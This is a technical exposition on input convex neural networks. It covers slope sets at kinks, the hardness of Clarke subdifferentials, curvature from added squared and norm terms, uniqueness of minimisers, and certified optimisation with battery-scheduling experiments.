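| Unit | Argument | Allowed multipliers | Weight on x | Share of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer ReLU | 0 | Any ν from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | ν | 1 | ν |
| ReLU(−x) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The slope equals ν, so the slope set is [0, 1]. This matches the two pieces that meet there, with slopes 0 and 1.

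The rule also accounts for switching units that have no effect. At x = 0, both first-layer units of f switch, but the outer unit is off and has a multiplier of 0. Both first-layer caps are therefore 0, so the only slope is 0.

This description stays short even when the slope set has many corners. For |x₁| + … + |x_d| at the origin, d multipliers, each ranging from 0 to 2, describe the cube of slopes. For any pure ReLU ICNN, the allowed multipliers satisfy linear inequalities, so two LPs per entry of the slope give that entry's smallest and largest values at a given point. The network has a kink at that point exactly when the two values differ for some entry, in which case the LPs have found two different slopes.

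Because of rounding, a user must decide how close to zero an argument must be to count as zero. In a convex network, a large threshold cannot produce a false bound, because any multipliers within their caps give a plane on or below the output. However, the plane may be slightly below the output at the chosen input. For f at x = 0.999, the outer argument is −0.001. Treating it as zero allows the slope 1, which gives the line x − 1. This line is 0.001 too low at that input but is still a valid lower bound everywhere.

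Liu and colleagues matched PyTorch's slopes to within rounding error at 250 smooth inputs. PyTorch cannot check a whole slope set, so at a kink they measured the change in output directly. They built a function of two inputs with a squared term and with one ReLU and one norm, both at zero at the origin. From there they took steps of 10⁻⁷ in 1,000 directions and compared the measured rates of change with the rates from the slope set. The mean difference was 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The squared term curves the function's graph, and over steps of that length the curvature alone produces an average difference of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the discrepancy comes from the measurement, not from the formula.

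In the same experiment, the single slope chosen by the usual convention understated the true rate of change by at least 0.94 in all 1,000 directions. The experiment used one small function built to have a kink, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how large the gap is in trained networks.

### The same task in a general ReLU network

For nonconvex functions, the Clarke subdifferential usually replaces the slope set. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes it for piecewise affine functions as the set of slopes of all the pieces that meet at the point, together with all weighted averages of those slopes. For a convex function, it equals the slope set.

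The interval rule doesn't compute this set for an ordinary network. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0, letting each ReLU derivative range from 0 to 1 gives every number from 0 to 2. The only true slope is 1, and the rule provides no way to identify it.

Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* that it is NP-hard to find two different Clarke slopes at an input, or the only one if there is just one, for a program built from addition, subtraction and ReLU. An algorithm that is fast on every such program is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Even deciding whether the function has a kink at the input is NP-hard. Both results still hold when every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

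Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input, positive for true and negative for false. "Or" becomes a maximum, "and" becomes a minimum, and "not" becomes a minus sign. A ReLU around each clause keeps the output from going below 0. For example, "b and not b" becomes min{ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)}, which is 0 everywhere because no value of b makes the formula true. "(b or c) and (not b or c)" becomes

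min{ReLU(max{x, y}), ReLU(max{−x, y})},

which equals 1 at (1, 1), where both variables are true. If some assignment makes the formula true, the network is positive in some direction from the origin and has a kink there. Otherwise it is flat. Finding a second slope at the origin therefore settles whether the formula can be true, and with n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to consider.

An ICNN cannot encode formulas this way because a minimum is generally not convex. A ReLU network computes the minimum as min{a, b} = a − ReLU(a − b), which needs a negative weight after the ReLU. The ICNN's sign rule forbids that weight, and without it the two LPs per input are enough to find a second slope or rule one out.

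Testing for a slope of zero is also hard. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) builds a function from a network of nodes and links. The function's Clarke subdifferential at the origin contains 0 if some k nodes are all linked to one another, and otherwise its only member is a slope of size ½. Even an approximate test would therefore solve a well-known hard search problem. Finding a zero also wouldn't guarantee a minimum, as it does for a convex function. At x = 1 the Clarke subdifferential of g runs from −0.5 to 1, which includes 0, but g has a peak there.

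Finding one correct slope is much easier. Kakade and Lee choose a random direction and treat each ReLU as on or off according to its state after a tiny step in that direction. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0, a step in either direction turns exactly one unit on, and the result is 1. Their method takes at most about six times as long as running the program, while Bolte and colleagues' analysis gives a factor of five for ordinary backpropagation. Programmers must code operations such as ReLU in a suitable way, and the standard test of whether x ≥ 0 qualifies. So users of ordinary networks can avoid false slopes with little extra computation, but they lack an efficient way to know whether they have found every correct slope.

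### How much kinks matter

The kinks of a ReLU network lie on finitely many flat boundaries with no volume, so an input drawn at random from a continuous range almost never lands on one. The kinks rarely harm training either. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that the values automatic differentiation returns agree with the function along almost every path, which is enough to prove that the standard training method converges.

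Rounding makes exact zeros more common than this theory suggests. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and ran it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each set, they compared the results of backpropagation when the ReLU derivative at zero was set to 0 and when it was set to 1. With 16-bit numbers, the results differed for every set of weights. With 32-bit numbers, the default in PyTorch, they differed for 40 per cent, and with 64-bit numbers for none. A set of weights counted as affected if even one image gave different results, so these figures overstate how often a single calculation lands on a kink. They are still a reason to use 64-bit numbers when a slope matters.

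Optimisation is different because it leads towards kinks. A ReLU network is affine inside each piece, so its output there is either constant or can be lowered by moving to a nearby input. A unique minimum must therefore lie on a kink. In a convex network with d inputs, at least d + 1 pieces meet at that minimum, so a network with ten inputs has at least eleven slopes there. If a planner adds a curved term to the network's output, the minimum can move off the kinks, but it may also stay on one.

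Problems also arise before the optimiser reaches the kink. The reported slope of max{x, −2x} is 1 to the right of the minimum and −2 to the left, however close the input is to 0, so an optimiser that stops only when the slope is small may never stop.

A user of a convex network can work around this without the full set of slopes. One slope from each side shows that the output is at least x and at least −2x, so it is never below 0. With more inputs, the same proof may need d + 1 slopes from well-chosen points, whereas the multiplier rule gets them all from a single point. For an ordinary network, neither approach proves anything about the rest of the function. For example, the slopes of g on either side of x = 2 are −0.5 and 1, as they could be around a minimum of a convex function, but g is lower at x = 0.

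## Can curvature be read from the weights?

A supporting slope gives a lower bound on the output, but doesn't show how far above the bound the output lies. That depends partly on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A pure ReLU network has no curvature inside its linear pieces, whether or not it is convex. Other convex networks add squared or smooth terms that curve, and for some of them the weights alone give a minimum curvature that holds everywhere.

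### What curvature describes

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in input i changes as input j increases. For a Hessian H and a direction p of length 1, the number pᵀHp is the curvature in that direction. A short move of length t along p changes the output by about

t·sᵀp + (t²/2)·pᵀHp,

where s is the slope. At a smooth minimum the slope is zero, so only the curvature term remains. If the curvature is 100 in some direction, a move of 0.1 raises the output by 0.5. If it is 0.01, the same move raises the output by 0.00005. A planner has to get the first direction right but has plenty of freedom in the second.

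Convexity fixes the sign of curvature, because pᵀHp is never negative where a convex function has a Hessian H. It does not fix the size, since 0.01x² and 100x² are both convex. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside each linear piece. Automatic differentiation therefore gives a second derivative of 0 for both f and g, even at kinks, where no second derivative exists.

A function can rise quickly away from its minimum even when its Hessian is zero nearby. The function max{x, −2x} has no curvature on either side of its minimum at 0, but moving 0.1 from that point raises the output by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the direction. A ReLU network bends only at its kinks, so the slope set is more informative there than the Hessian.

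### Adding squares and norms

*SOC-ICNN* adds two kinds of curved term to the output of a ReLU ICNN:

F(x) = F_ReLU(x) + Σ (α_h/2)‖B_h x + e_h‖² + Σ λ_g‖A_g x + d_g‖.

The numbers α_h and λ_g cannot be negative, but the entries of the matrices and offsets can have any sign because the square or norm of an affine function is always convex. The square and norm terms take x directly and feed only into the output. The design is named after second-order cone programs, which extend LPs by allowing constraints such as ‖Ax + d‖ ≤ t. The output of the full network is the optimal value of such a program, just as the output of a ReLU ICNN is the optimal value of an LP.

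Liu and colleagues derive the Hessian at any input where no ReLU argument and no norm is zero. Write u_g for A_g x + d_g, û_g for u_g divided by its length, and I for the identity matrix. Then

H = Σ α_h B_hᵀB_h + Σ (λ_g/‖u_g‖) A_gᵀ(I − û_gû_gᵀ)A_g.

The ReLU layers add no curvature. Each squared term has gradient αBᵀ(Bx + e), which is affine in x, so its Hessian is the constant matrix αBᵀB. Each norm term has gradient λAᵀû, which depends only on the direction û of u. Stretching u therefore adds no curvature, but moving it perpendicular to u turns û and changes the gradient. The formula divides by ‖u‖ because the same perpendicular step turns a long vector less than a short one.

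Take, for example,

F(x) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + (x₁ − 1)² + 5‖x‖

at the point (3, 4), where ‖x‖ = 5 and û = (0.6, 0.8). The table gives each term's Hessian, row by row, and its curvature in two directions: straight away from the origin, and at right angles to that.

| Term | Hessian at (3, 4) | Curvature along (0.6, 0.8) | Curvature along (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
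| (x₁ − 1)² | (2, 0), (0, 0) | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 5‖x‖ | (0.64, −0.48), (−0.48, 0.36) | 0 | 1 |
| F | (2.64, −0.48), (−0.48, 0.36) | 0.72 | 2.28 |

At (6, 8), which is twice as far from the origin, the norm contributes half as much to the Hessian, while the squared term contributes the same amount. F has no Hessian at the origin because the norm has a kink there.

A reader can therefore compute the squared terms' share from the weights without choosing an input. The other terms can only add to it. This strengthens the tangent bound. For any supporting slope s at x and any other input x′,

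F(x′) ≥ F(x) + sᵀ(x′ − x) + Σ (α_h/2)‖B_h(x′ − x)‖².

This holds because a squared term exceeds its tangent by exactly (α/2)‖B(x′ − x)‖², and the rest of the network is convex, so it never falls below its tangent. In the example, the excess is (x₁′ − x₁)², which is zero when only x₂ changes, so the weights do not guarantee any curvature in that direction.

Suppose the squared terms together have curvature of at least μ > 0 in every direction. Then every input whose output is within ε of the minimum lies within √(2ε/μ) of the input that minimizes the output. With μ = 2 and ε = 0.01, that distance is 0.1. A pure ReLU ICNN has no positive μ, so this bound does not apply to it.

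Adding squares to an ordinary ReLU network doesn't have the same effect. The function g(x) + 0.1x² has a second derivative of 0.2 inside every piece, but its slope drops by 1.5 at x = 1. The function has a local minimum of 0.9 at x = 2 and a global minimum of 0 at x = 0. A Hessian that is positive wherever it exists therefore doesn't prove that a function is convex unless the kinks also bend upwards.

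### The formula and automatic differentiation

Liu and colleagues compared the Hessian from their formula with PyTorch's second derivatives at 100 smooth inputs of a random, untrained network with ten input variables. The mean difference was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. When they used the slope and Hessian at one input to predict the output nearby, the error shrank with roughly the cube of the distance, as it should if both are correct. So the formula gives the same matrix as automatic differentiation at a smooth input, and its practical advantage is speed.

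They measured that advantage with Newton's method, which approximates the function near the current input by a quadratic with the same value, slope and Hessian, then moves to the quadratic's minimum. The test problems had 20 inputs and a known minimum, and the search never reached a kink. In the hardest problems, the largest curvature was 10,000 times the smallest, and gradient descent, which uses only slopes, had not reached the accuracy target after 20,000 steps. Newton's method took one step on problems whose only curved terms were squares and two on those that also had norms.

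These step counts were the same whether the Hessian came from the formula or from PyTorch. The formula made inference 7.2 times faster on the problems with only squares, cutting the median time from 7.6 to 1.1 milliseconds, and 10.4 times faster on those with norms, cutting it from 43 to 4.1 milliseconds. A single step is expected in the first group because Newton's method is exact on a quadratic. The authors designed these problems by hand, so the timings don't show how often the search would avoid kinks in a trained network.

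*COMMET* (Alheit, Peirlinck and Kumar, 2025) also replaces automatic differentiation with hand-derived first and second derivatives, for networks that model how materials deform, including ICNNs. It runs more than a thousand times faster than a traditional implementation, but part of the gain comes from processing many points of the material at once. Deriving the derivatives by hand doesn't require convexity, so an ordinary network with smooth activations could benefit in the same way.

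### Does a curved function need a huge ReLU network?

*SOC-ICNN* argues from its lower bound on the number of pieces that ReLU networks are inefficient at approximating curvature. To derive the bound, suppose a function has curvature of at least μ in every direction, and a maximum of N affine functions stays within ε of it throughout some region. Take two inputs on the same piece, a distance r apart. At their midpoint, the curved function lies at least μr²/8 below the straight line joining its values at the two inputs. The approximation is straight between them and is off by at most ε at each point, so μr²/8 ≤ 2ε. Each piece is therefore at most 4√(ε/μ) across.

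Among shapes of a given width, a ball has the largest volume. Dividing the volume of the region by the volume of the largest possible piece gives, for d inputs,

N ≥ V/(ω_d·2ᵈ) · (μ/ε)^(d/2),

where V is the volume of the region and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For ‖x‖² on that ball, μ is 2 and the two volumes cancel. With ten inputs and an error of 0.01, the bound is 50⁵, or about 3 × 10⁸ pieces.

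K ReLU units can produce up to 2ᴷ pieces, so the bound proves only that the network needs at least 29 units.

About 220 ReLUs are enough to approximate ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x₁₀² to within 0.01 when each input is between −1 and 1. The network can approximate each square separately. The range from −1 to 1 is divided into 23 equal segments of width w, and straight lines connect the points on the curve t² at the ends of each segment. These lines are too high by at most w²/4. Lowering them by w²/8 leaves an error of at most w²/8, or about 0.00095, so the ten errors add up to less than 0.01. Each approximation has 22 kinks and needs one ReLU per kink. The slope increases at every kink, so the weights after the ReLUs are positive and the whole network is an ICNN with one hidden layer.

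This network has 23¹⁰ pieces, or about 4 × 10¹³, on the cube that contains the ball. It easily satisfies the lower bound with a few hundred units. Halving the error takes only about 1.4 times as many units. The construction also works for other convex quadratics, because the unrestricted input weights can rotate the axes so that the function again becomes a sum of squares. Convex functions that don't split up in this way may need far more units, but counting pieces cannot prove that they do.

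In the experiments in *SOC-ICNN*, networks with squares and norms were much more accurate than ReLU ICNNs with a similar number of parameters. On ten convex target functions with 50 inputs, their average relative error was 0.099, compared with 0.772 for the ReLU ICNNs. On the target ½‖x‖², the errors were 0.077 and 0.873.

A single squared term can represent ½‖x‖² exactly, so the error of 0.077 must come from training. Training probably explains much of the ReLU network's error too. If the inputs are spread evenly over a box centred on zero, three well-placed ReLUs per coordinate bring the relative error below 1 per cent. A one-layer ICNN of that kind has 7,851 parameters, fewer than the 9,683 in the tested one. The squared terms evidently make curved functions much easier to learn, but these results don't show that ReLU networks of this size cannot represent such functions.

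Better fits didn't always lead to better decisions. In six optimisation tasks with ten inputs, the average regret was 0.179 for networks with only squares added, 0.197 for those with both squares and norms, and 0.234 for ReLU ICNNs.

### Softplus networks

Another way to get curvature is to replace ReLU with a smooth activation. Softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), is convex and increasing, so an ICNN can use it without any other change. The network then has no kinks, so it has a single slope at every input, which automatic differentiation returns.

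Softplus has a curvature of 0.25 at t = 0 but only about 0.00005 at t = 10. A softplus network's Hessian is a sum of nonnegative contributions from its units, but each contribution depends on the input. So unlike a squared term, softplus units give no positive minimum curvature that holds at every input.

Smooth activations such as softplus also round off corners that should be sharp. Softplus exceeds ReLU by about 0.69 at t = 0. The sharper version log(1 + e^(100t))/100 reduces this gap to 0.007, but its curvature at zero is 25. In the experiments with 50 inputs, softplus barely improved the average error, from 0.772 to 0.763. In the decision tasks, its average regret was 0.507, more than twice that of ReLU.

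A softplus network can still be described exactly as an optimisation problem, though not as an LP. Requiring each hidden value to be at least the softplus of its argument gives a convex problem with curved constraints, and its optimal value is the network's output for the same reason as in the LP. *SOC-ICNN* argues that smooth activations also sacrifice the exact optimisation description, but this is true only of the LP. The tangent bound still holds too. A softplus network does lose the finite list of affine functions and the LP methods that depend on it.

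### Networks built from one-dimensional curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn a separate one-dimensional function for each connection, and each unit adds up the outputs of its incoming functions. *Input Convex Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (Deschatre and Warin, 2025) makes this design convex by requiring every function to be convex and, after the first layer, nondecreasing. A user can plot each learned function in the resulting network, called an ICKAN, and see where it bends.

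They build the functions in two ways. The piecewise-linear version learns a starting value, a starting slope and nonnegative slope increases. Like a ReLU network, it has zero curvature between kinks. It also keeps an LP description, because each function is a maximum of a few straight lines.

The cubic version joins smooth curves and restricts their values so that the slope never decreases. For example, if the slope is 0 at t = 0 and 3 at t = 1, the function must rise by between 1 and 2. The curve t³ gives the smallest allowed rise and 3t² − t³ the largest. This version has nonzero curvature, but Deschatre and Warin prove only for the piecewise-linear version that large enough networks can approximate any convex function with bounded slopes on the unit cube.

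The plots are easiest to read when the network has only one layer. The output is then a sum of functions of single inputs, so its Hessian is diagonal and each curve shows the full effect of its input. With two layers, for instance, an ICKAN can compute (x₁ + x₂)² by forming x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ in the first layer and squaring the positive part of each in the second. The first-layer plots are then all straight lines, and the curvature appears only in plots whose horizontal axis is a hidden value.

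ICKANs also take longer to train. On a three-input test function, 100 training steps took 0.54 seconds for a piecewise-linear ICKAN and 0.14 seconds for the best ICNN, although the ICKAN had about a tenth as many parameters. Its error was also somewhat larger. With seven inputs, an ICKAN that also learned the positions of its kinks was more accurate than the best ICNN, but the test function, a sum of one-dimensional functions plus a quadratic, suits this design. *SOC-ICNN* reports a much worse result for ICKANs on a different target, with relative errors between 8.9 and 11.9. A network that always outputs zero would have a relative error of 1, so these errors suggest a failed fit rather than a limit on what ICKANs can represent.

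*Can KAN CANs?* (2025) independently develops a similar network for material laws, using smooth splines that continue as straight lines outside a fixed range.

In *Shape-Preserving Networks*, Suau, Edwards and colleagues (2026) have the network learn the curvature itself. For each input, a small network outputs a positive number that serves as the second derivative, and integrating twice gives the function. A user could in principle read the curvature straight from the small network, but the software works on a grid and draws straight lines between grid points, so the curvature is again zero almost everywhere. Suau and colleagues consider this negligible with 50 to 100 points per input.

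Their networks can also include terms that depend on two inputs at once, but then the guarantee covers only curvature in each input separately. This is weaker than an ICNN's guarantee, because a function can curve upwards in each input without being convex. For example, x₁² + x₂² + 3x₁x₂ curves upwards in x₁ and in x₂, but along the line x₂ = −x₁ it equals −x₁², which curves downwards. Its tangent plane at the origin is 0 everywhere, but the function equals −1 at (1, −1), so the tangent plane isn't a lower bound.

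## Does convexity guarantee a single optimum?

Convexity guarantees that every local minimum is a global minimum. It doesn't guarantee that only one input reaches the minimum, or that any input does. This matters for inference by optimisation, where the decision is the input that minimises a trained network's output.

### Why every local minimum is global

A local minimum is an input whose output is no higher than the output at any nearby input. Suppose h is convex, x is a local minimum, and some other input x′ has a lower output. Convexity then gives, for every λ above 0 and up to 1,

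h(x + λ(x′ − x)) ≤ (1 − λ)h(x) + λh(x′) < h(x).

When λ is tiny, the input on the left is very close to x, yet its output is lower than h(x). That contradicts the assumption that x is a local minimum, so no such x′ exists.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x′, so it also works when only some inputs are allowed, as long as the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points. If the set isn't convex, a local minimum may not be global. For example, if only x ≤ −2 or x ≥ 3 is allowed, f has a local minimum of 3 at x = −2, but f(3) = 2. A car that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right has a similar gap between its allowed paths, and a convex cost function doesn't remove it.

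For the nonconvex function g, the result of gradient descent depends on where it starts. The method moves in small steps against the slope. From x = 1.5, where the slope is −0.5, it moves right and settles near x = 2, where g is 0.5. From x = 0.5, it moves left and settles near x = 0, where g is 0. A search that checks only inputs close to x = 2 cannot detect that a better one exists.

### One minimum value, possibly many minimisers

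Chen and colleagues write that ICNNs guarantee a solution that is "unique and globally optimal". Convexity doesn't guarantee a unique minimiser, because more than one input can reach the minimum value. The function f equals its minimum value, 0, at every input from −0.5 to 1, so one solver could return −0.5 and another 1, and both would be right.

The minimisers of a convex function form a set without gaps. If a and b are both minimisers, so is every point between them, because convexity prevents the output there from being higher than the minimum, and no output can be lower.

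A convex function may also have no minimiser. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), approaches 0 as x decreases but never reaches it. F(x) = x, which an ICNN can compute, is unbounded below. A pure ReLU ICNN has a minimiser whenever its output is bounded below, because it consists of finitely many affine pieces. Any ICNN has one if its inputs are restricted to a closed and bounded set, such as a box that includes its edges.

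| Function | Minimum value | Minimisers |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | Every x from −0.5 to 1 |
| f(x) + 0.1x² | 0 | x = 0 |
| max{x, −2x} | 0 | x = 0 |
| log(1 + eˣ) | None, but values approach 0 | None |
| x | None, and no lower limit | None |

Strict convexity, a stronger condition than convexity, guarantees at most one minimiser. A function is strictly convex if its graph lies strictly below the line between any two of its points, except at the ends. If it had two minimisers, the midpoint between them would have a lower output, which is impossible. Strict convexity doesn't guarantee that a minimiser exists, since softplus is strictly convex and has none. A pure ReLU network is never strictly convex, because it is affine inside each piece, but it can still have a single minimiser, as max{x, −2x} does.

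A function h is strongly convex if h(x) − (μ/2)‖x‖² is convex for some μ > 0. Such a function has exactly one minimiser on any nonempty closed convex set. The tangent bound gains the term (μ/2)‖x′ − x‖², much as it did for networks with added squares. Far from x, this term outweighs the linear one, so distant inputs have higher outputs than x. Excluding them leaves a closed and bounded set, where a minimiser must exist. It is unique because strong convexity implies strict convexity.

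Adding (μ/2)‖x‖² to any ICNN makes it strongly convex but can change the decision. For example, adding 0.1x² to 0.1|x − 3| moves the minimum from x = 3 to x = 0.5.

### Inference in 2017

Amos and colleagues first considered gradient descent, moving the input back into the allowed set whenever it left. The slope of a ReLU network doesn't shrink near a minimum, so steps of a fixed size can overshoot forever. For max{x, −2x} with a step size of 0.1, a search that starts at 0.05 moves to −0.05, then to 0.15, then back to 0.05. Gradually shrinking the steps solves this, but the user has to choose the step sizes, and the method doesn't show how far the current output is from the minimum.

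The tangent-collecting method does show this, but it may need as many tangents as there are inputs, and it has to solve a fairly complex problem at every step. Amos and colleagues therefore developed a variant, the bundle entropy method, for inputs between 0 and 1. It adds the negative entropy

Σ [x_i log x_i + (1 − x_i) log(1 − x_i)]

to the network's output. The curvature of this term in each input is 1/(x_i(1 − x_i)), which is at least 4, so the sum is strongly convex and has one minimiser.

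The entropy term also makes each step easier. If the rows of a matrix G are the slopes collected so far, the next input to try is

x = 1/(1 + exp(Gᵀλ)),

entry by entry, where λ is a list of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. With five tangents, the solver only has to find five weights, even if the network has thousands of inputs. The cost is a change in the problem. On the range from 0 to 1, the function x has its minimum at 0, but adding the entropy term moves the minimiser to about 0.27.

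They tested the method by completing photographs of faces. The network received the left half of a face, and the optimiser searched for values for the 2,048 pixels of the right half that gave the lowest output. After training, the mean squared error was 833.0 with the bundle entropy method and 872.0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent on a network without the sign rule gave 850.9. Under gradient descent, the error was therefore slightly higher with the sign rule than without it, but the rule made possible the bundle entropy method, which had the lowest error of the three. These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single comparison.

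The LP for the forward pass can also find the minimum exactly if x is treated as an unknown alongside the hidden values. Amos and colleagues judged this impractical because the LP has an unknown for every hidden unit, and standard solvers must repeatedly invert large matrices. Those solvers also made little use of the graphics processors that speed up ordinary network calculations.

### Dual-certified inference

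Liu and colleagues use the whole slope set both to search for a minimum and to prove that they have found one. Their method, dual-certified inference, must also handle limits on the input. For example, if x must lie between 2 and 4, the minimum of f is at x = 2, even though the slope there is 1 rather than 0, because x can't go any lower.

Constraint normals account for such limits. A normal at x is a vector n for which nᵀ(z − x) ≤ 0 for every allowed input z. Inside the allowed set, the only normal is 0. At x = 2 in the example, every n ≤ 0 is a normal, and n = −1 cancels the slope. Whenever a supporting slope s and a normal n add up to zero, x is a minimiser, because for every allowed z

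F(z) ≥ F(x) + sᵀ(z − x) = F(x) − nᵀ(z − x) ≥ F(x).

The converse also holds, so the method looks for this cancellation:

1. Run the network at x and recover its slope set.
2. Among all sums of a slope and a normal, find the one closest to zero. Call this vector p and its length R, the residual.
3. If R is zero, stop, because x is a minimiser.
4. Otherwise, try a step in the direction −p, and keep halving it until the output falls by enough.
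5. If a limited number of halvings doesn't work, take a proximal step. This means moving to the allowed input z that minimises F(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2γ), where γ is a fixed positive number.

Moving along −p lowers the output because p is the closest point to zero in the convex slope set. Every slope g in that set therefore satisfies gᵀp ≥ R², so the output initially falls at a rate of at least R² along −p.

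A single slope does not guarantee this. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = max{x₁, −2x₁} + |x₂|. At the point (0, 3), its slopes are (s, 1) for every s from −2 to 1. The one closest to zero is (0, 1), so the method leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers x₂. Automatic differentiation might return (1, 1) instead. Moving against that slope lowers both inputs by a small amount t, which raises the first term by 2t and lowers the second by t, so F increases by t.

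The proximal step is needed because the slope set describes only the pieces that meet at x. Suppose a search on max{x, −2x} has reached x = 0.0001. The slope there is 1, and after ten halvings the shortest step is about 0.001. That step overshoots the kink and raises the output from 0.0001 to about 0.0018. A proximal step with γ = 8 lands exactly on 0, where the slope set contains zero, so the method can stop.

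A proximal step never raises the output, and its solution is unique because the added squared-distance term makes the problem strongly convex. But each step is slow because it has to take the whole network into account. Liu and colleagues prove that the output approaches the minimum if the steps are exact and the inputs whose output is no higher than the starting point's form a closed, bounded set. Softplus alone has no minimum, so it fails the second condition.

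At smooth inputs inside the allowed set, a version that uses the Hessian to measure distance becomes Newton's method.

### What a small residual proves

On a computer, the residual is rarely exactly zero. If F is strongly convex, a small residual still limits the gap between the current output and the minimum value F*:

F(x) − F* ≤ R²/(2μ).

To see why, note that every allowed z satisfies

F(z) ≥ F(x) + pᵀ(z − x) + (μ/2)‖z − x‖².

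The right side is lowest at z = x − p/μ, where it equals F(x) − R²/(2μ), so F cannot be lower than that. With μ = 0.001 and R = 2 × 10⁻⁵, F(x) is within 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the minimum. The same reasoning only places the minimiser within R/μ = 0.02 of x, so the certificate bounds the minimum value much more tightly than the decision that achieves it.

Without strong convexity, a small residual doesn't guarantee that the output is close to the minimum. The function 0.001|x| has a residual of only 0.001 at x = 1,000, but its output there is 1 above the minimum. If no two allowed inputs are more than D apart, convexity alone limits the gap to RD, where R is the residual. An ordinary ReLU network has neither this guarantee nor the one that strong convexity provides.

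### Tests on kinks and on trained networks

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on 24 strongly convex functions with 10 or 30 inputs. They built these functions by hand so that each minimiser lay on kinks from ReLUs, norms or both, and the usual single slope there had a length of at least 0.1. Each method ran 48 times, from two starting points per function.

They also tested 90 battery-scheduling problems, using three trained networks on 30 days each. Each day's schedule consisted of twelve numbers between −1 and 1. The table compares dual-certified inference with four alternatives. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from recent slopes, and L-BFGS-B is its version for inputs with upper and lower limits. Gradient sampling combines slopes from random nearby inputs. The general convex solver works on the full optimisation problem that describes the network.

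| Method | Kink tests solved | Mean time | Battery tests solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with automatic differentiation | Not tested | – | 92.2% | 20.4 ms |
| L-BFGS or L-BFGS-B | 0% | 710 ms | 94.4% | 7.0 ms |
| Gradient sampling | 68.8% | – | Not tested | – |
| General convex solver | 100% | 94 ms | 100% | 241 ms |
| Dual-certified inference with curvature | 100% | 672 ms | 100% | 3.1 ms |

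The 0 per cent for L-BFGS partly reflects a strict standard. A run counted as solved only if its scaled output was within 10⁻⁸ of the minimum, its input was within 0.0002 of the minimiser, and its residual was at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. The median L-BFGS run had an output gap of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and ended 0.015 from the minimiser, which might be good enough for some uses. But L-BFGS could not detect the minimum from one slope. Gradient sampling made a more serious mistake in 12.5 per cent of runs, reporting success at an input that failed the standard.

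The general solver also solved every kink problem, about seven times faster than dual-certified inference. Both methods also solved all 60 larger problems, which had 25 to 200 inputs. The general solver took an average of 11 seconds and dual-certified inference took 29. So the reliability seems to come from convexity and a complete description of the network, which other convex solvers can also use.

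On the trained battery networks, dual-certified inference was about 78 times faster than the general solver. But relying on single slopes caused far fewer failures there than in the kink tests. L-BFGS-B wrongly reported success in five of the 90 cases (5.6 per cent). Plain gradient descent failed slightly more often but never wrongly reported success.

A further test used 95 hand-built functions, most with constraints such as boxes and balls. Dual-certified inference solved 94.7 per cent of them without the proximal step and the remaining five with it. Using a proximal step every time also solved all 95 but took nearly five times as long.

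### A certified minimum of the wrong function

The battery schedules were nearly perfect solutions to the learned problem and poor solutions to the real one. In practice they cost more than leaving the battery idle, while a conventional cost formula with forecasts did far better. Let C be the real cost, F the learned cost, x̂ the chosen schedule and x* the schedule with the lowest real cost. The regret splits into three parts:

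C(x̂) − C(x*) = [C(x̂) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x*)] + [F(x*) − C(x*)].

A certificate ensures that the middle part is at most a tiny positive number, but it doesn't limit the other parts, which are the network's errors at the two schedules. Minimisation can make these errors worse because it favours schedules whose cost the network underestimates.

The results fit this explanation. Schedules with a certificate had an average regret of 2.165, compared with 2.173 for all schedules, so better optimisation could have reduced regret very little. The sign rule wasn't the obstacle either, since the real cost in this experiment is a convex function of the schedule.

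The task requires great accuracy because a day's operation costs about 865 and a battery run with perfect foresight saves only 1.16, or 0.13 per cent. Errors that would look negligible in a prediction test can therefore eliminate the whole saving. The forecast method started from the correct cost formula and only had to estimate demand and wind, whereas the network had to learn the formula from sampled schedules.

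### One context at a time

A certificate in a partially convex network, like the bound from a slope, holds only for the current context. The planner has to solve the problem again when electricity prices change.

If a user can also adjust the context, false minima can return. The function F(x; y) = |x − y| + g(y) is convex in x for every context y. For any y, the minimum over x is at x = y, where F equals g(y). A search over both x and y can therefore stop at x = y = 2, where the output is 0.5, even though the output at x = y = 0 is 0.

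A small change in context can also cause a large change in the decision. For F(x; y) = f(x) + yx, the minimiser is −0.5 when y is 0.01 and 1 when y is −0.01. Someone comparing the two decisions might conclude that the context matters a great deal, although the minimum value changes by only 0.005. Strong convexity prevents such jumps. For example, adding 0.05x² to F moves the two minimisers to −0.1 and 0.1.

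### Convexity over repeated steps

Controllers often apply a network repeatedly. A building controller, for instance, might predict the temperature 15 minutes ahead, feed the prediction back into the network, and continue for eight hours. Even if the network is convex, the whole chain may not be. The function h(x) = |x| − 1 is an ICNN, but applying it twice gives

h(h(x)) = ||x| − 1| − 1,

which equals −1 at x = −1 and x = 1 but rises to 0 between them.

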